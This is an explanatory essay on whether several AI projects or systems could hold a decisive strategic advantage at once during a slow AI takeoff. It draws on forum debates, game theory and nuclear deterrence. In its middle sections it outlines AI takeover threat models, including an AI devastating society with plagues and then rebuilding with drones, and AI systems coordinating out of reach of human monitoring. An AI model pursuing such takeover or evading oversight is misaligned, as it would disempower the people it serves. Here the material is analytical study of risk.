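# Whether several AI projects could hold a decisive strategic advantage at once, and what follows for a slow takeoff

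## The terms and the origin of the argument

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead, in technology or otherwise, large enough to take over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what could happen if machines outperformed people at nearly every intellectual task. Writers on AI risk have since used it to ask whether one AI system, or the company or government behind it, could gain control of everyone else. They have mostly assumed that only one project could have a DSA. Many have also thought that no project will have one if AI develops gradually, with several projects advancing side by side. In 2019 a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, suggested instead that several AI systems could have a DSA, one after another or at the same time, and that uncertainty could keep each of them from using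 it.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defines a DSA as "a level of technological and other advantages" that would enable an AI "to achieve complete world domination". The words "and other" make the definition broad, since allies, money and surprise all count. KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, includes a dispute over how broad it is. A participant, JoshuaFox, offered the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as an example, in which a few hundred men with superior technology twice overthrew empires of millions. Others objected that epidemics were a major cause of the Spanish victories and that many local rebels had joined the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, now known for his forecasts of AI progress, answered that an AI could have such help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the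 AI advising one of them or manipulating events from behind the scenes. The participants could not agree on whether Cortés had had a DSA even though they knew how the conquests had ended, and judging beforehand would be harder.

Whether an actor has a DSA also depends on who else is around. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The entry also says that domination may require much more than the power to threaten destruction, because a ruler may have to be safe from existing and future attacks. On Bostrom's wording, the ability to destroy civilisation does not give an AI a DSA if the AI would destroy itself as well, since it would not be there to rule.

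A project could have a DSA without using it. In his chapter, Bostrom asks separately whether the frontrunner among AI projects will get a DSA and whether a project that had one would use it to form a "singleton", his word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He gives risk aversion as one reason a project might hold back. Even a singleton could interfere very little with the rest of society, as Sebastian_Hagen remarked in KatjaGrace's reading group. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the post under which the LessWrong comment appeared, Kokotajlo also separated having a DSA from using it, because he thought that people who had made their AI safe might decline to take over the world and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. Here, "holder" means any AI system, company, state or coalition that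 has a DSA, whatever it then does.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thought a fast takeoff would probably leave a single project in front, because two independent projects were unlikely to go through it in the same few days. Several projects could go through a slow takeoff together, with none far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. He left both outcomes open for a moderate takeoff.

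Later writers used the terms differently. In the debate that led to the 2019 comment, a slow takeoff (also called a "soft" takeoff) is continuous and takes months to years, with several projects advancing together. Much of this range is therefore what Bostrom called moderate, where he had declined to predict whether one project or none would hold a decisive strategic advantage.

Slow and fast takeoffs differ in continuity as much as in duration. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and the best-known proponent of the slow view, has described a fast takeoff as one in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. In a slow takeoff, growth passes through that intermediate stage, and weaker AI systems transform the economy before the strongest ones arrive. Kokotajlo reports Christiano's slogan for this future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster".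 At that pace, a century of industrial change would take one to ten years, which is slow only compared with a takeoff that takes a week.

### Why a slow takeoff seemed to leave nobody with the advantage

*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that people generally treat slow takeoff as the safer kind. The essay itself finds slow takeoff more likely to turn out well, but not unambiguously safer. Slow takeoff was supposed to be safer partly because no single project could seize control.

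Kokotajlo described the argument as he had heard it from others, then argued against it. According to this argument, sudden jumps in technological capability are very rare, and one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Growth should therefore be spread across many projects, with ideas passing between them through trade and theft. The leader will always have rivals that are only slightly weaker, and they can form coalitions to offset its lead.

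The size of the world economy adds to the difficulty. KatjaGrace's reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant, diegocaleiro, thought the requirement too strong, because a project might need to control only a small, well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or might steal wealth faster than others could create it. Christiano answered that theft would work only for a project that was better at it than everyone else, and that a dominant firm was more likely to have its own assets confiscated. He allowed that if some resource, such as AI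 research capacity, suddenly became far more important than anyone had expected, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Without rapid changes like that, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

The billion-dollar starting point is out of date because the leading AI companies now spend many times as much, and a larger project has less far to grow. The argument about close rivals does not depend on the figure. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on an AI safety wiki, interprets Christiano as saying that when one project reaches the critical level of capability, the runners-up will have AI that is almost as capable, and they can fight back with some effect.

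Another page on that wiki, *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, shows how closely people had tied a DSA to a sudden jump. It compares five views on several questions, including whether one project suddenly gets far ahead of the rest of the world combined and whether a single project can get a DSA. Both answers are yes for Eliezer Yudkowsky, the theorist most associated with fast takeoff, and no for Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson. They are also no for Eric Drexler, who expects many specialised AI services instead of one general agent, though his DSA answer has a question mark. Only Kokotajlo's view allows a DSA without a sudden jump. The page calls that combination a little unstable, because a project with a DSA but no large lead in AI could probably produce one soon afterwards.

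### The comment of 2019

Kokotajlo published his post on LessWrong on 23 August 2019. He accepted Christiano's slogan for the sake of argument and put the chance that a single project or AI could still gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, because at such speeds a lead of months could equal decades of industrial-era progress. He illustrated the advantage of a decades-long lead with chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead means winning about nine times in ten. He supposed that if all of 1939 Germany were moved back to 1910, it would be rated about 400 points above the entire world of that year.

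In *All of ryan_b's Comments + Replies*, an Alignment Forum page that also shows the name Ryan Blough, ryan_b broadly agreed that a DSA was still plausible in a slow takeoff but objected to the example of 1939 Germany in the world of 1910. Germany in 1939, ryan_b argued, depended on trade and supply networks that did not exist in 1910, and Tsarist Russia could not have sold it what the Soviet Union sold it until 1941. Kokotajlo answered that the German army would conquer western Europe before the economy collapsed, or else the economy would adapt within a year or two and the conquest would follow. ryan_b doubted both, arguing that the tanks would "literally runout of gas" because Germany had begun the real war without enough fuel and munitions in reserve to finish it, and the industry of 1910 could not have made up the shortfall in quantity or quality.

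ryan_b's general point in this dispute over logistics was that strategic advantage is "fully contextual". ryan_b argued that moving a power out of its own time to simplify a comparison changes the thing being compared, and gave the example of the American invasion of Afghanistan. Most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the Soviet-Afghan war, which ended in 1989, and ryan_b thought this came very close to Kokotajlo's thirty-year gap. That is generous, since the invasion began only twelve years after the war ended, and the gap reaches thirty years only if it is counted from when the weapons were designed. The United States was still vastly stronger, yet ryan_b judged the invasion a political defeat for it. The Taliban retook Kabul two years after the exchange.

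ryan_b took from Afghanistan the lesson that one cannot separate capability from goals as neatly as people usually assume. American forces could remove a government in weeks and could not, in twenty years, leave behind one that lasted. Whether they had a decisive local advantage depends on which of these they were trying to do. The same ambiguity affects a DSA, because "complete world domination" could mean destroying all opposition or governing the survivors, and a project might be capable of the first and not the second.

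ryan_b then warned against another common assumption, that everyone in the model has perfect information, and used the argument about several holders to illustrate the warning. In a slow takeoff, ryan_b expected multiple AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems able to do the full range of human intellectual work), each with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) during a different "window" of time. These systems, ryan_b wrote, "do not execute it for uncertainty reasons". ryan_b added that, strictly speaking, nothing seemed to prevent two entities from having a DSA simultaneously, just as the United States and the Soviet Union both had "extinction-grade nuclear arsenals".

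These remarks differ in strength, and a reader can accept some without the others. The commenter currently expects several AIs to have windows at different times, but claims only that two could have a DSA at once, and supports that possibility with a single comparison. The comparison is also inexact, because an arsenal that can cause extinction gives its owner the power to destroy the world, which is less than the power to dominate it.

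ryan_b used uncertainty only to explain why AIs with windows at different times do not act, and did not say what they would be uncertain about. Given the warning about perfect information, the likeliest reading is that an AI might not know it had a decisive strategic advantage, or might not trust its estimate enough to stake everything on it. ryan_b also did not say what would restrain two AIs that had the advantage at the same moment. The superpowers are an awkward guide here, because much of their restraint is usually put down to each side being fairly sure that the other would retaliate.

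Kokotajlo conceded more than he contested. He called himself "just an armchair general" who might well be wrong about 1939, and said he liked the point that several projects could hold a DSA at once, though he did not develop it. Both he and ryan_b said they were unsure what Afghanistan implied for AI, and ryan_b closed by recommending Martin van Creveld's *Supplying War*, a history of military logistics.

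The argument began as a two-sentence aside, and it needs more detail before anyone can judge it. If complete domination by one party requires defeating every other, it is not obvious that two parties can both be capable of it, even in principle. If they can, it is also unclear how rival projects would come to have their windows at nearly the same time, and how long those windows would stay open. The effect of uncertainty is in doubt too. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* also compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons but draws nearly the opposite lesson, that whoever gets it first has a strong incentive to use it before a rival catches up. And if several projects did hold a decisive advantage and refrained from using it, a slow takeoff would differ from both the single-winner contest Bostrom feared and the balance among near-equals its proponents expected, and how safe it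 was would still have to be worked out.

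## Can two parties both be able to take over?

Two parties can both be able to take over the world if each would need to move first to succeed. Similarly, either of two people can eat the last biscuit on a plate, although they cannot both eat it. Any number of parties can hold this kind of decisive strategic advantage (DSA), called a first-strike advantage, at the same time. A party with an unconditional advantage would prevail whatever its rivals did, even if they attacked first, so only one party can have that kind at a time.

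### Prevailing whatever rivals do

Two parties cannot both have an unconditional advantage. If A and B both had one, each would have a plan that gave it complete control whatever the other did. If both carried out their plans in the same war, A would win because its plan works against anything B does, and B would win for the same reason. But they cannot both win, because only one party can have complete control.

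Logicians who study games have a general form of this argument. A player can "force" an outcome if the player has a strategy that brings it about no matter what the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logics for Analyzing Games* (2019) gives the name "consistency of powers" to the principle that if one player can force an outcome, no other player can force its opposite. It writes this as {i}φ → ¬{j}¬φ, where {i}φ means that player i can force φ to be true at the end of the game. So if A can force an outcome in which A rules the world, B cannot force one in which B rules instead, because that would make "A rules the world" false.

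If A has an unconditional advantage, A would prevail even if B moved first, so B would not prevail by moving first. So none of A's rivals has a DSA of any kind. If two rivals have a DSA at the same time, each would prevail only by moving first.

The limit of one holder applies to parties that have no members in common. Another entry in the encyclopedia, *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017), states the principle for groups: if a group can force an outcome, the players outside it cannot force the opposite. Two groups that share members can both have this power. The entry's main example is the Council of the European Economic Community under its original voting rules. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Adopting a proposal from the Commission took 12 of the 17 votes, so France, Germany and Italy could decide such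 a vote together, and so could France, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. Three AI projects would be in a similar position if any two could overpower the third. Each of the three possible pairs would have an unconditional advantage, and the result would depend on which pair formed.

### Prevailing only by moving first

"A wins if A moves first" and "B wins if B moves first" can both be true, because they describe different courses of events. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives the example of the revolver in the Old West, which allowed either of two men to kill the other but did not ensure that both would die. Until one of them draws, each is able to win the fight.

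The same is true when victory is only likely. Suppose A and B would each win 90% of the wars in which they moved first and lose the other 10%.

| Who moves first | A's chance of winning | B's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 90% |

Each row describes a single war, so its chances add up to 100%. Both parties can have a first-strike advantage because the two 90% figures are in different rows and so describe different wars. For A's advantage to be unconditional, A would need 90% in both rows, which would leave B with 10% however the war began. Striking second instead of first cuts either side's chance of winning from 90% to 10%, so each has reason to fear delay.

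The table does not cover a war in which both attack at once. Each might then have an even chance of winning, or they might ruin each other and leave nobody in control. Neither side can rule out such a war, since each chooses when to attack. If A could be sure of moving first, perhaps because it needed a day to prepare and B needed a month, A would prevail whatever B did. A's advantage would then be unconditional, and B would never get the chance to use its own. Two parties can therefore have first-strike advantages over each other only while either could still move first.

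The same reasoning applies to more than two projects. Ten projects could each be able to overpower the other nine by moving first, and the winner would depend on which one did. ryan_b's suggestion that two entities could have a DSA simultaneously is therefore coherent, but it holds for rivals only if their advantages depend on striking first.

*The Strategic Nuclear Balance during the Cold War*, a set of university course notes, gives a measure of how much depends on moving first. Let D1 be the damage the United States could do to the Soviet Union in an all-out first strike, and D2 the damage it could still do after absorbing a Soviet first strike, with d1 and d2 the same quantities for the Soviet Union. The notes measure instability by (D1 − D2) × (d1 − d2). The product is large when each side can do great damage by striking first and little by striking second, which the notes call a "delicate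 balance". It is zero under an American monopoly, because the Soviet Union could do no damage in either case, so the notes class the monopoly as stable. Stability in this sense means only that the two sides don't both have a reason to hurry. A party with an unconditional advantage can wait, so the score would be low, but that would not make its rivals any safer.

### Destroying a rival and ruling over it

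The measure in the course notes is damage alone, and two parties can each be able to damage the other. Schelling contrasted a balance of terror in which either side can obliterate the other with one in which both can do it no matter who strikes first. In the latter case each side has a second-strike capability, meaning forces that could survive an attack and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. Albert Wohlstetter had made the same distinction in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, where he argued that deterring an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it.

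If both sides have a second-strike capability, moving first brings ruin instead of control. "A wins if A moves first" and "B wins if B moves first" are then both false, so neither side has a DSA over the other, even though each could wipe the other out. Two sides with "extinction-grade" arsenals, ryan_b's example, therefore don't necessarily both have a DSA. A better example would be two powers whose forces were so exposed that either could disarm the other in a surprise attack, provided that the winner could go on to rule.

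Schelling's treatment of weapons shows why the size of an arsenal is a poor guide to whether its owner can take over. A weapon gives its owner a reason to strike first if it can find and destroy the other side's missiles and bombers, but not if it can only hurt people. Schelling also reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have only a 10% chance of surviving, since about 200 would be left in either case. An attacker that wants to rule has to deal with those 200, however many bombers it has.

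In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define a DSA as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. They argue that getting one requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, and they doubt that this is technically possible. They also note that America's adversaries might expect any American DSA to be temporary. That seems to conflict with "indefinitely", unless the advantage is one that a state could make permanent by acting but would lose by waiting (in ryan_b's terms, a closing window).

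Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists three requirements for mutual deterrence: leaders who are able and willing to retaliate, forces that survive the attack, and a way to inflict harm the attacker cares about. To have a DSA, an attacker must be able to remove at least one of these. A strike on the leadership might leave nobody to order retaliation, and a perfect strike on missile silos and submarines would leave nothing to fire. Shelters or missile defences might make retaliation bearable for the attacker, and a dictator indifferent to citizens' deaths may find it bearable even without them.

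Pimpale concludes that a DSA should include the "plausible political will" to use it, so two parties with identical weapons might differ in whether they have one. He imagines a biological weapon that would kill 99% of people and spare a chosen few who were immune. A terrorist group might accept that result, while a democratic government would not. Bostrom, by contrast, treated having the advantage and being willing to use it as separate questions. Under Pimpale's definition, a project that refused on principle to take over the world would no longer count as having a DSA, but one that held back only because it was unsure of success might. Bostrom's usage is better for judging ryan_b's argument, which is about parties that have the advantage and do not use it.

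Two powers that deter each other may still each be far stronger than everyone else. Neither would have a DSA in Bostrom's sense, since complete world domination includes dominating the other. Yet two AI systems could each be able to end human government, whatever the other did. Two parties cannot both be able to force opposite results, but these results are compatible, because one system's removal of human governments would not undo the other's. It would matter little to the people who lost power that the systems could not conquer each other.

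Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, calls the lesser power to cause a disaster a "major strategic advantage" and sets the threshold at a risk of serious global harm with ten million or more deaths. Any number of parties can have this power unconditionally, because one catastrophe does not prevent another. Sotala points out that it does not require superhuman ability, since whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

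### How small an edge might be enough

The argument about close rivals compares the leading project with the runner-up. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Sotala instead compared attack with defence, arguing that to gain a DSA, an AI needs some offensive capability that overcomes humanity's defences. On this view, the gap between the leader and the runner-up may not matter. If attack is easier than defence, a small edge in one crucial skill could be enough, and two projects of nearly equal ability could both have that edge.

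In Sotala's example, an AI takes over without being better than people at everything. Its biological weapons overpower the world's biological defences, and it has moderate skill in logistics and production. It releases plagues that devastate human society, then uses legally purchased drone factories to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned facilities. In the 2018 piece Sotala calls the necessary skills "crucial capabilities" and names social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as candidates. One project might therefore become able to take over through biological warfare, and another through hacking.

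Sotala relies on the security writer Bruce Schneier for the claim that attack is easier than defence. Attackers adopt new technology sooner than institutions do, and law and bureaucracy do not slow them down. Defenders have to stop every attack, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. A single plague can cost millions of dollars to contain, and new variants may be easy to produce. Yet Schneier also observed that society mostly wins, because attackers cannot do enough damage to destroy the underlying social system. The biological scenario assumes that an AI could do that much damage, but Sotala does not estimate how large an advantage it would need. The advantage needed would also change over time, since better defences raise the skill an attacker needs.

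An attacker must also be able to rebuild. An AI that ran on electricity from human-run power stations would gain nothing by destroying civilisation if it could not run power stations itself. This requirement distinguishes a DSA from the power to destroy, and it may be harder to meet than the offensive one, though it is likely to become easier. Vadim Kosoy noted in a comment on Sotala's post that an AI will find it easier to survive without people as infrastructure becomes more automated. Sotala allows one exception: an AI that believed people were about to destroy it might attack without knowing whether it could rebuild.

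How much an AI can destroy without harming itself depends on what it shares with its opponents. States avoid engineered pandemics partly because the disease could spread to their own people. An AI with no biological parts would not face that danger, but one that depended on the human economy would have to spare it. An AI's goals also affect how much destruction it would accept. An AI that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi might accept the end of civilisation, while one that wanted to make living people happy would need a gentler method of takeover, and probably more skill.

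These considerations make it more plausible that several parties could hold an advantage at once, but mainly an advantage over humanity. A plague that defeated human governments would not harm a rival AI unless the rival needed people to keep it running. To have a DSA in the full sense, the attacker would also have to disable the rival, and an edge over human medicine would not help with that. In 2018, Sotala described a case in which two competing AI systems could each potentially achieve a DSA if they prepared for long enough, but neither has one yet.

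### Groups of AI systems and degrees of success

So far, each holder of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) has acted alone or in a deliberate coalition. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses DSA to mean roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans, and he also considers AI systems that do this without acting together. He distinguishes four kinds of DSA.

| Kind of DSA | What would be true |
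|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI system could take over without the cooperation of any other. |
| Coordination | A set of AI systems could take over by working together, and they are able to coordinate. |
| Short-term correlation | People would lose power if a set of AI systems all sought power in harmful ways within a short period, even without coordinating. |
| Long-term correlation | People would lose power if a set of AI systems did the same over a longer period. |

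Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any unilateral DSA by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist each AI system. But they may need other powerful AI systems to do this. If only systems B, C and D can restrain system A, then all four together may be able to take over, which would give them a coordination DSA. They might still be unable to coordinate, because people might be able to monitor all their communication. Cutting off communication would not remove a short-term correlation DSA, however, since many systems might react in similar ways to the same war or cyberattack. A long-term correlation DSA doesn't require the systems to act so close together in time, but this also gives people more time to respond. If two systems misbehave six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins.

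These categories describe different situations from the one ryan_b had in mind, in which several rivals could each take over. Each of those rivals would have a unilateral DSA, whereas a coordination DSA belongs to a group. Carlsmith says that correlation DSAs stretch the term, because systems that do not coordinate may have no common strategy. It is more accurate to call a set of such systems dangerous than to say that it holds a DSA.

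The number of holders also depends on what counts as one AI system. Carlsmith tends to treat copies as a single agent if they have a common origin and work towards the same consequences in the world. If each copy cared about what happened to itself in particular, they would be different agents. A thousand copies of one model could be one holder or a thousand potential rivals, depending on their goals. Systems from different companies would be separate agents even if their goals happened to be similar.

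The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which maps how hypotheses about catastrophic AI risk depend on one another, describes three routes to a DSA. Several advanced AI systems could form a coalition that has one. The earliest system could gain one before it has competitors. In a world with several advanced systems, one of them could also gain a DSA over everyone else, including the other systems. Each route requires governments, laws and other institutions to fail to prevent it, and rival AI projects are among the obstacles. The last route is the closest to ryan_b's scenario. The project describes a single system gaining a DSA this way, but if the advantage depends on moving first, several systems could have one at the same time.

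How many parties could take over at once depends partly on how much power a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) requires. As an upper limit, the project assumes that a system producing more than half of the world's output would already have taken over most of the world without fighting. Only one party could have a DSA if it required that much output. But much less might be enough. Hitler gained control of Germany mainly through politics, without first owning half its economy, and Napoleon built his Grande Armée while he was conquering Europe. If manipulation or a single offensive skill is enough, the limit of one party doesn't apply.

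Carlsmith adds that any takeover attempt has some chance of success. There may be a succession of AI systems, each more likely to succeed than the last, with no exact moment at which one gains a DSA. The number of holders then depends on how high a chance of success counts as a DSA. If three projects would have chances of 95%, 80% and 60% when moving first, a threshold of 90% gives one holder and a threshold of 50% gives three.

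Two rivals could also both have an unconditional DSA if a DSA required only a guaranteed 40% chance of ruling the world. Suppose A can guarantee itself a chance *a* of ruling the world whatever B does, and B can guarantee itself a chance *b* whatever A does. Then *a* + *b* cannot exceed 100%, because both guarantees have to hold in the same war. This means that at most one party can be assured of better than even odds, but both could be assured of 40%.

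## How several projects could reach the advantage at overlapping times

Two projects can have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) at the same time only if the lag between them is shorter than the leader's window, the period during which the leader has its DSA. Measured lags between the top AI companies are now a matter of months. Nobody knows how long a window would last, because no AI project has had a DSA.

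### When two windows overlap

Suppose a rival is three months behind the leader, and the same capability would give either of them a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). If the leader's DSA lasts two months, it ends a month before the rival can gain one, and nobody has a DSA during that month. If it lasts twelve months, the rival gains its own DSA after three months and both have one for the remaining nine, unless something ends the rival's sooner.

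The two projects would share those nine months only if the rival became able to attack before either side became able to survive an attack. The leader's advantage could be unconditional for at most the first three months, and after that each project would prevail only by moving first. If the rival arrived with a second-strike capability, the leader's window would close that day, with no overlap.

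Defenders can also remove an opportunity for every project at once. If an AI could take over by exploiting a flaw in widely used software, repairing the flaw would end the leader's decisive strategic advantage. A rival that found the same flaw a month later would gain nothing from it and would need a better method than the leader had needed.

A slow takeoff does not in itself make overlap more likely. If everything took ten times as long, a three-month lag and a two-month window would become thirty months and twenty months, and the rival would still arrive too late. Slowness helps only if it lengthens windows more than lags, and it could easily do the reverse. Suppose governments need a year to replace vulnerable software, regardless of how fast AI is improving. If a slower takeoff stretched a rival's lag from two months to two years, the rival would arrive after the software had been replaced.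 However, people who expect a slow takeoff also tend to expect ideas to spread among many projects, which would keep lags short and favour overlap more than the slowness itself does.

A leader whose preparations for a takeover take longer than its lead will face an equally capable rival before it can act. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and needs six months to build the factories and drones for a takeover. The rival reaches the same capability when the leader is halfway through. If the rival's plan also takes six months, the leader will still be ready first, in month six rather than month nine, but it will spend the second half of its preparations facing an opponent that may understand what it is doing and try to sabotage it. If the rival's plan takes only one month, the rival will be ready in month four, before the leader.

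### How far ahead a project would have to be

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a slow takeoff could make fairly ordinary leads decisive. He began with military history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were soon obsolete themselves. A pilot in a dogfight against aircraft thirty years older would be limited only by ammunition. Any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in the way.

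He then adjusted the thirty years for faster progress. If AI brings progress at ten times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, thirty years' worth takes three years. At a hundred times the pace, it takes less than four months. Leads of that size are common in technology, so he thought an AI project could plausibly have one.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to show how a project might keep its lead. Each project makes discoveries and decides whether to publish or hoard them. Everyone can use a published idea, but only the discoverer can use a hoarded one. The project with the most hoarded ideas therefore has more ideas to work with than any other project, even if the rest of the world together discovers far more. This was his answer to people who said a leader would have to out-innovate everyone else combined.

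Hoarding works only if the ideas stay secret and the project stays solvent. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would still be much as they are now. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought an entire economy leaks far more than one company. DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year, and he saw no reason a leading project could not live on investors' money for five years or so.

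In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet", and leaks, sales and spying cut the leader's one-year lead to six months. He mistakenly equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At ten to a hundred times the industrial pace, they would be worth only 5 to 50 years. They would reach thirty years only if the pace were at least sixty times as fast, so a six-month lead would be decisive in only part of the range he was considering.

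The argument also counts against ryan_b's suggestion that several AIs could have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) at once. If a DSA means being thirty years' progress ahead of every rival, no two rivals can both have one, since each would have to be far ahead of the other. When people asked Kokotajlo whether the weaker projects would unite against the leader, he said that he expected two or three coalitions of almost equal strength, but none of them would have a DSA by his own test.

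### Income and starting size

Paul Christiano objected that hoarding technology is expensive. A company lets others use its technology because they pay for it, and it spends the money on developing more. A project that refuses to sell has less income than its competitors, so it falls behind in computing power and everything else that money buys. Christiano also argued that if a project's technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world by selling products.

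Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could take over that way, because a company that successful would be nationalised, taxed or copied. But he conceded that in an economy growing very fast, the investors who could afford the leading project one year would be far poorer than the people funding its competitors a year later. A project that hoarded its ideas would still have the most, but its lead would shrink along with its share of the funding. He suggested that a government could avoid this by taxing the whole booming economy and spending the revenue on a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as growth sped up, so by the end they disagreed mainly about companies.

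Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a company can sell access to its technology while keeping the technology itself secret. Google does this with its search engine, and the leading AI companies now do much the same with their models. This weakens Christiano's objection but doesn't eliminate it, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers it buys, a practice known as distillation.

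Another commenter objected to the thirty-year figure itself. Kokotajlo had taken it from the largest countries, whose economies were already not far from the size of the world's, and applied it to much smaller AI projects. A country with an eighth of the world's output needs three doublings to match the whole, while a project that spends a billion dollars a year, about 1/100,000 of world output, needs about seventeen. So most of the explanation of how such a project took over would have to be about how it grew to the size of a large country, which the thirty-year comparison doesn't cover.

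Kokotajlo liked the point and said that he should think more about how the figure changes with size. He also thought income was a poor measure of how close someone is to ruling, since Cortés landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and ruled it three years later. Kokotajlo later explained that he was imagining a company that gained control of the American government through lobbying and activism aided by AI, not one that went to war with the United States. This would probably happen after the company's own AI systems had taken it over. Size matters less in a takeover of that kind, but a thirty-year lead in ships and aircraft also matters less, which makes the historical argument much weaker.

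### Why a lead shrinks when progress speeds up

Kokotajlo himself raised the most damaging objection in his 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he said that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. One is the number of ideas that the leader has and its rival lacks, and the other is the time the rival needs to catch up. When everyone innovates faster, a lead of the same number of ideas lasts for less time.

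Suppose projects discover 100 ideas a year at the industrial pace. A three-year lead is then 300 ideas, and the thirty-year lead that Kokotajlo thought decisive is 3,000. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a rival can find 300 ideas in 0.3 years, so the leader's lead in time falls by nine-tenths even though it has kept every idea it was hoarding. The leader is also still 2,700 ideas short of 3,000.

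| Pace of progress | Ideas a year | Time to find 300 ideas | Time to find 3,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial era | 100 | 3 years | 30 years |
| Ten times as fast | 1,000 | 0.3 years | 3 years |
| A hundred times as fast | 10,000 | 11 days | 0.3 years |

The table lists 0.3 years twice, which makes the mistake easy to repeat. A 0.3-year lead amounts to 3,000 ideas at a hundred times the industrial pace, which would be decisive, but only 300 ideas at ten times the pace. Keeping a three-year lead while progress becomes ten times as fast means expanding the hoard from 300 ideas to 3,000. Kokotajlo judged this almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

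He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. A car that enters the ramp three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top, although the distance between the cars has grown. This is what happens if every project keeps all its ideas to itself. More realistically, the leader might discover 10% of its new ideas itself and take the other 90% from public research. Most of the acceleration then comes from public research, which acts like a strong wind blowing on both cars, so the lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time.

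The leader's share of all progress therefore matters a lot. Suppose there are 1,000 new ideas a year and the leader finds 10% of them itself. It adds 100 a year to its hoard, so it needs 27 years to go from 300 to 3,000, even if nothing leaks and its rivals hoard nothing. With 30% it needs nine years. At 10,000 ideas a year, those times fall to 2.7 years and less than a year. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive strategic advantage. These figures make his view plausible if progress is very fast, but much less plausible at the lower end of his range.

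Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. He no longer claimed that a project could easily keep a lead of 0.3 to 3 years as technological progress sped up, though he still believed that such a lead would probably be decisive and that leads of this length were common. A commenter replied that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as technology, which would make hoarding easier than in earlier accelerations. Kokotajlo agreed, but did not know whether this effect was strong enough to offset the shortening of leads.

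The correction makes a single winner less likely and brings rivals closer together in time. Whether it also makes several holders more likely depends on whom they have to beat. Suppose the leader is 300 ideas ahead of its rival and 3,000 ahead of the armies, companies and governments it would have to overpower, so the rival is already 2,700 ahead of those defenders. If the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, it will reach the leader's current position in 0.3 years. If the defenders have adopted few new ideas in the meantime, both projects will be able to overpower them, though each would still need a way to disable the other.

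Another commenter on the review doubted that projects would follow one another along a single track. Progress in any one capability tends to come in a burst, when researchers first pursue it successfully and easy discoveries remain. Since projects start with different strengths, they are likely to have their bursts in different capabilities. The commenter distinguished a "broad" DSA, a systematic advantage across many capabilities, from a "tall" one, an overwhelming advantage in a single important capability. Two projects could have tall advantages at the same time, even if one were a year behind on a general measure.

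### Gaps between AI projects in 2025 and 2026

The leading AI companies are very close by most measures. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The scores work like chess ratings, so a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, enough to win about 56%. In early 2023, OpenAI had led Google by 205 points, enough to win about 76%.

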